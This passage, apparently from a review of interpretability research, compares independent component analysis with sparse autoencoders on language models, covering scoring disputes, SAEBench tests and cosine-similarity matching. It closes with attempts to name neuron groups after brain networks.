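ICA also needs much less data and computation than SAEs. Liu and Han needed one million tokens per layer, whereas Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE. Training the whole collection took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a first look at a model, to help decide where a larger dictionary is worth the extra data and computation.

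### The 2023 comparison and the dispute over it

Cunningham and colleagues found in 2023 that SAE features were easier to interpret than ICA components. They scored 150 directions of each kind automatically. GPT-4 read five passages in which a direction was highly active and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activity at each token of ten other passages, half of them chosen for high activity and half at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

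In the residual stream of Pythia-70M, SAE features scored well above ICA components in the early layers. ICA did best among the alternatives, which included principal components, single neurons and random directions. By layer 4, ICA was comparable to the SAE, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage.

The SAE's lead is more likely due to sparsity than to its larger dictionary, because SAEs with fewer features than the layer had dimensions scored about as well as larger ones.

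Liu and Han blame ICA's poor reputation on the software used in several comparisons, including this one. The 2023 paper mentions that ICA converged slowly, which led the researchers to run it on less data than the SAEs. Failure to converge is a more plausible cause of ICA's poor result than a shortage of data, which is probably not to blame. ICA still had about 4 million activation vectors from the residual stream, four times as many as Liu and Han needed for larger models.

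The scoring may also have put ICA at a disadvantage because it used one explanation per direction, which cannot describe a component whose positive and negative sides respond to different text. Cunningham and colleagues report setting negative activity to zero for random directions and for single neurons in the residual stream, but do not mention doing so for ICA.

Barez and colleagues leave open whether ICA is a simple baseline or a method that researchers have underestimated. The newer work does not settle this, because it used human labels and different models. A direct test would apply the 2023 scoring separately to each side of converged ICA components from Pythia-70M.

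### Two benchmarks

Liu and Han compared ICA with public SAEs on two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of evaluations. In both tests, they split each ICA component into a positive and a negative half, because SAE features are never negative.

Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept. To identify world news in AG News, for example, the test averages each feature's activity over each article and keeps the k features whose averages differ most between world news and other articles. It then trains a simple classifier on those features. ICA performed about as well as the public SAEs in all three models. It did better than PCA and ITDA, a less compute-intensive way of building a dictionary. In one layer of Gemma, it also beat SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries.

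How much this tells us depends on how reliable the benchmark is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the benchmark on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, so the true quality of each SAE could be measured. Sparse-probing scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.87 with how well the SAEs recovered the features' directions, depending on the task and on k. But on the simplest task with k = 16, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate, even though their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. ICA and an SAE could therefore tie on this benchmark and still differ in quality.

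Matching an SAE may not be a high standard either. Chanin cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that random features did as well as trained SAEs on sparse probing, and Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that ordinary logistic regression outperformed SAEs. Researchers still disagree about what SAEs achieve. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to judge how effective SAEs are.

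The second test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether features can be removed selectively. It trains a classifier for each class, sets the N features most associated with one class to zero, and measures whether this harms the classifier for that class more than it harms the others. ICA did better than the public SAEs when N was small or moderate. The SAEs matched or overtook it at larger values, partly because removing 500 features takes away about a third of the 1,536 ICA halves in a full layer of GPT-2 Small but less than 2% of the SAE dictionary.

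ICA's lead on this test deserves little weight. When Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was 16% to 39% of their mean at small N, a range that overlaps the one where ICA did best. At the usual setting of N = 10, the correlation between scores and true quality in the synthetic data was −0.03. At N = 50 and above, scores fell as SAEs received more training. Chanin advises against using the test at all. Liu and Han cite this warning and say they treat the test as one diagnostic among several.

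### Do the two methods find the same directions?

Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the same-layer SAE feature whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to the component's neuron map. The table shows the lowest, median and highest of these similarities across the components they audited.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
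| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The typical match is much closer than chance, since the best of 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15 to any given component. But the typical match falls well short of 0.7, the threshold at which Paulo and Belrose counted features from two SAEs as the same.

A component and an SAE feature can match closely in activity even when their directions are only moderately similar. The SAE feature nearest the "after" component had a similarity of only 0.44, but it was the most active SAE feature at the token where that component was strongest. In each model's lowest-scoring example, the nearest SAE feature was inactive at the corresponding token.

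Close matches can help correct labels. A public website had labelled one Gemma feature as positive affirmations and encouragement, while the matching ICA component was labelled "Female-centered narrative". When Liu and Han tested the feature with a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty, its activity was 99.5. Changing the woman to a man reduced it to 77.0, and a sentence about a man who loves cars and football gave 40.8. None of these sentences is especially encouraging, so the ICA label is closer, but the feature's activity depended on the person's interests as well as their sex.

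The two methods also seem to divide text differently. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, one ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while most SAE features peaked at a single token or a short phrase. One would expect this difference from a penalty on activity, but the researchers chose the sentence themselves, and it may not be typical.

### From components back to modules

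The labels in this audit describe signed, weighted directions in one layer. The modules in the main study are unweighted sets of neurons from all layers, based on only ten components, so the audit's 85% success rate does not apply to them. Each of those ten components also has to account for far more of the model's activity than each of the 768 components for a single layer, so we should not expect many of them to have labels as narrow as "after".

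The labelling procedure does carry over to components from the main study, since it needs only a token course and a model to run test prompts through. After labelling a component, an analyst could check whether its module keeps the same meaning by recalculating the activity from the module's neurons alone and repeating the prompts. If the matched sentences no longer gave different results, the cut-off would have removed neurons essential to that meaning.

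### Naming groups of neurons after brain networks

Another way to name groups of neurons is to look for brain networks whose activity they predict. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this with BERT and three generations of Llama in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*. (This is not the team that studied massive activations.) They analysed each model separately on a single spoken story. The individuals in this study were 59 people who had listened to that story in a brain scanner.

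They recorded the MLP outputs of all layers, as in the main study, averaged them over the tokens spoken during each scan, and blurred the averages over time to imitate the delay in blood flow. They then used sparse dictionary learning instead of ICA to find 64 patterns of activity over time. They grouped the neurons by assigning each one to the pattern in which it had the largest weight, so these groups, unlike modules, cannot overlap.

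The researchers then used the 64 patterns to predict the activity of every voxel in each person's brain. For each pattern, they kept the voxels where its contribution was consistent across people and used the toolbox by Kong and colleagues to compare the resulting map with 17 known brain networks. One pattern in Llama 3, for example, was associated with higher activity in the language network and two salience networks, and lower activity in a visual network.

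Most patterns corresponded to several networks, so this method rarely gives a group of neurons a single name. The names can also mislead. For example, a visual network appeared in many maps, although the participants only listened to the story and the models process only text. A match shows that a group of neurons and a brain region became more or less active at similar points in the story, possibly for different reasons. If the story alternated between dialogue and description, neurons that respond to quotation marks could predict activity in a region that responds to changes in the speaker's voice.

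Sun and colleagues also conclude that more advanced models have a more compact, brain-like organisation. They base this partly on the patterns associated with higher activity in the visual network and lower activity in the language network. Correlations between these patterns varied less in Llama 3 than in the other models, with a standard deviation of 0.02 compared with 0.16 to 0.21. But Llama 3 had only three such patterns, so there were only three correlations. The researchers acknowledge that they used one story and the same number of patterns for every model. They describe no comparison with an untrained model, which would show how much of the match depends on what the models have learned.
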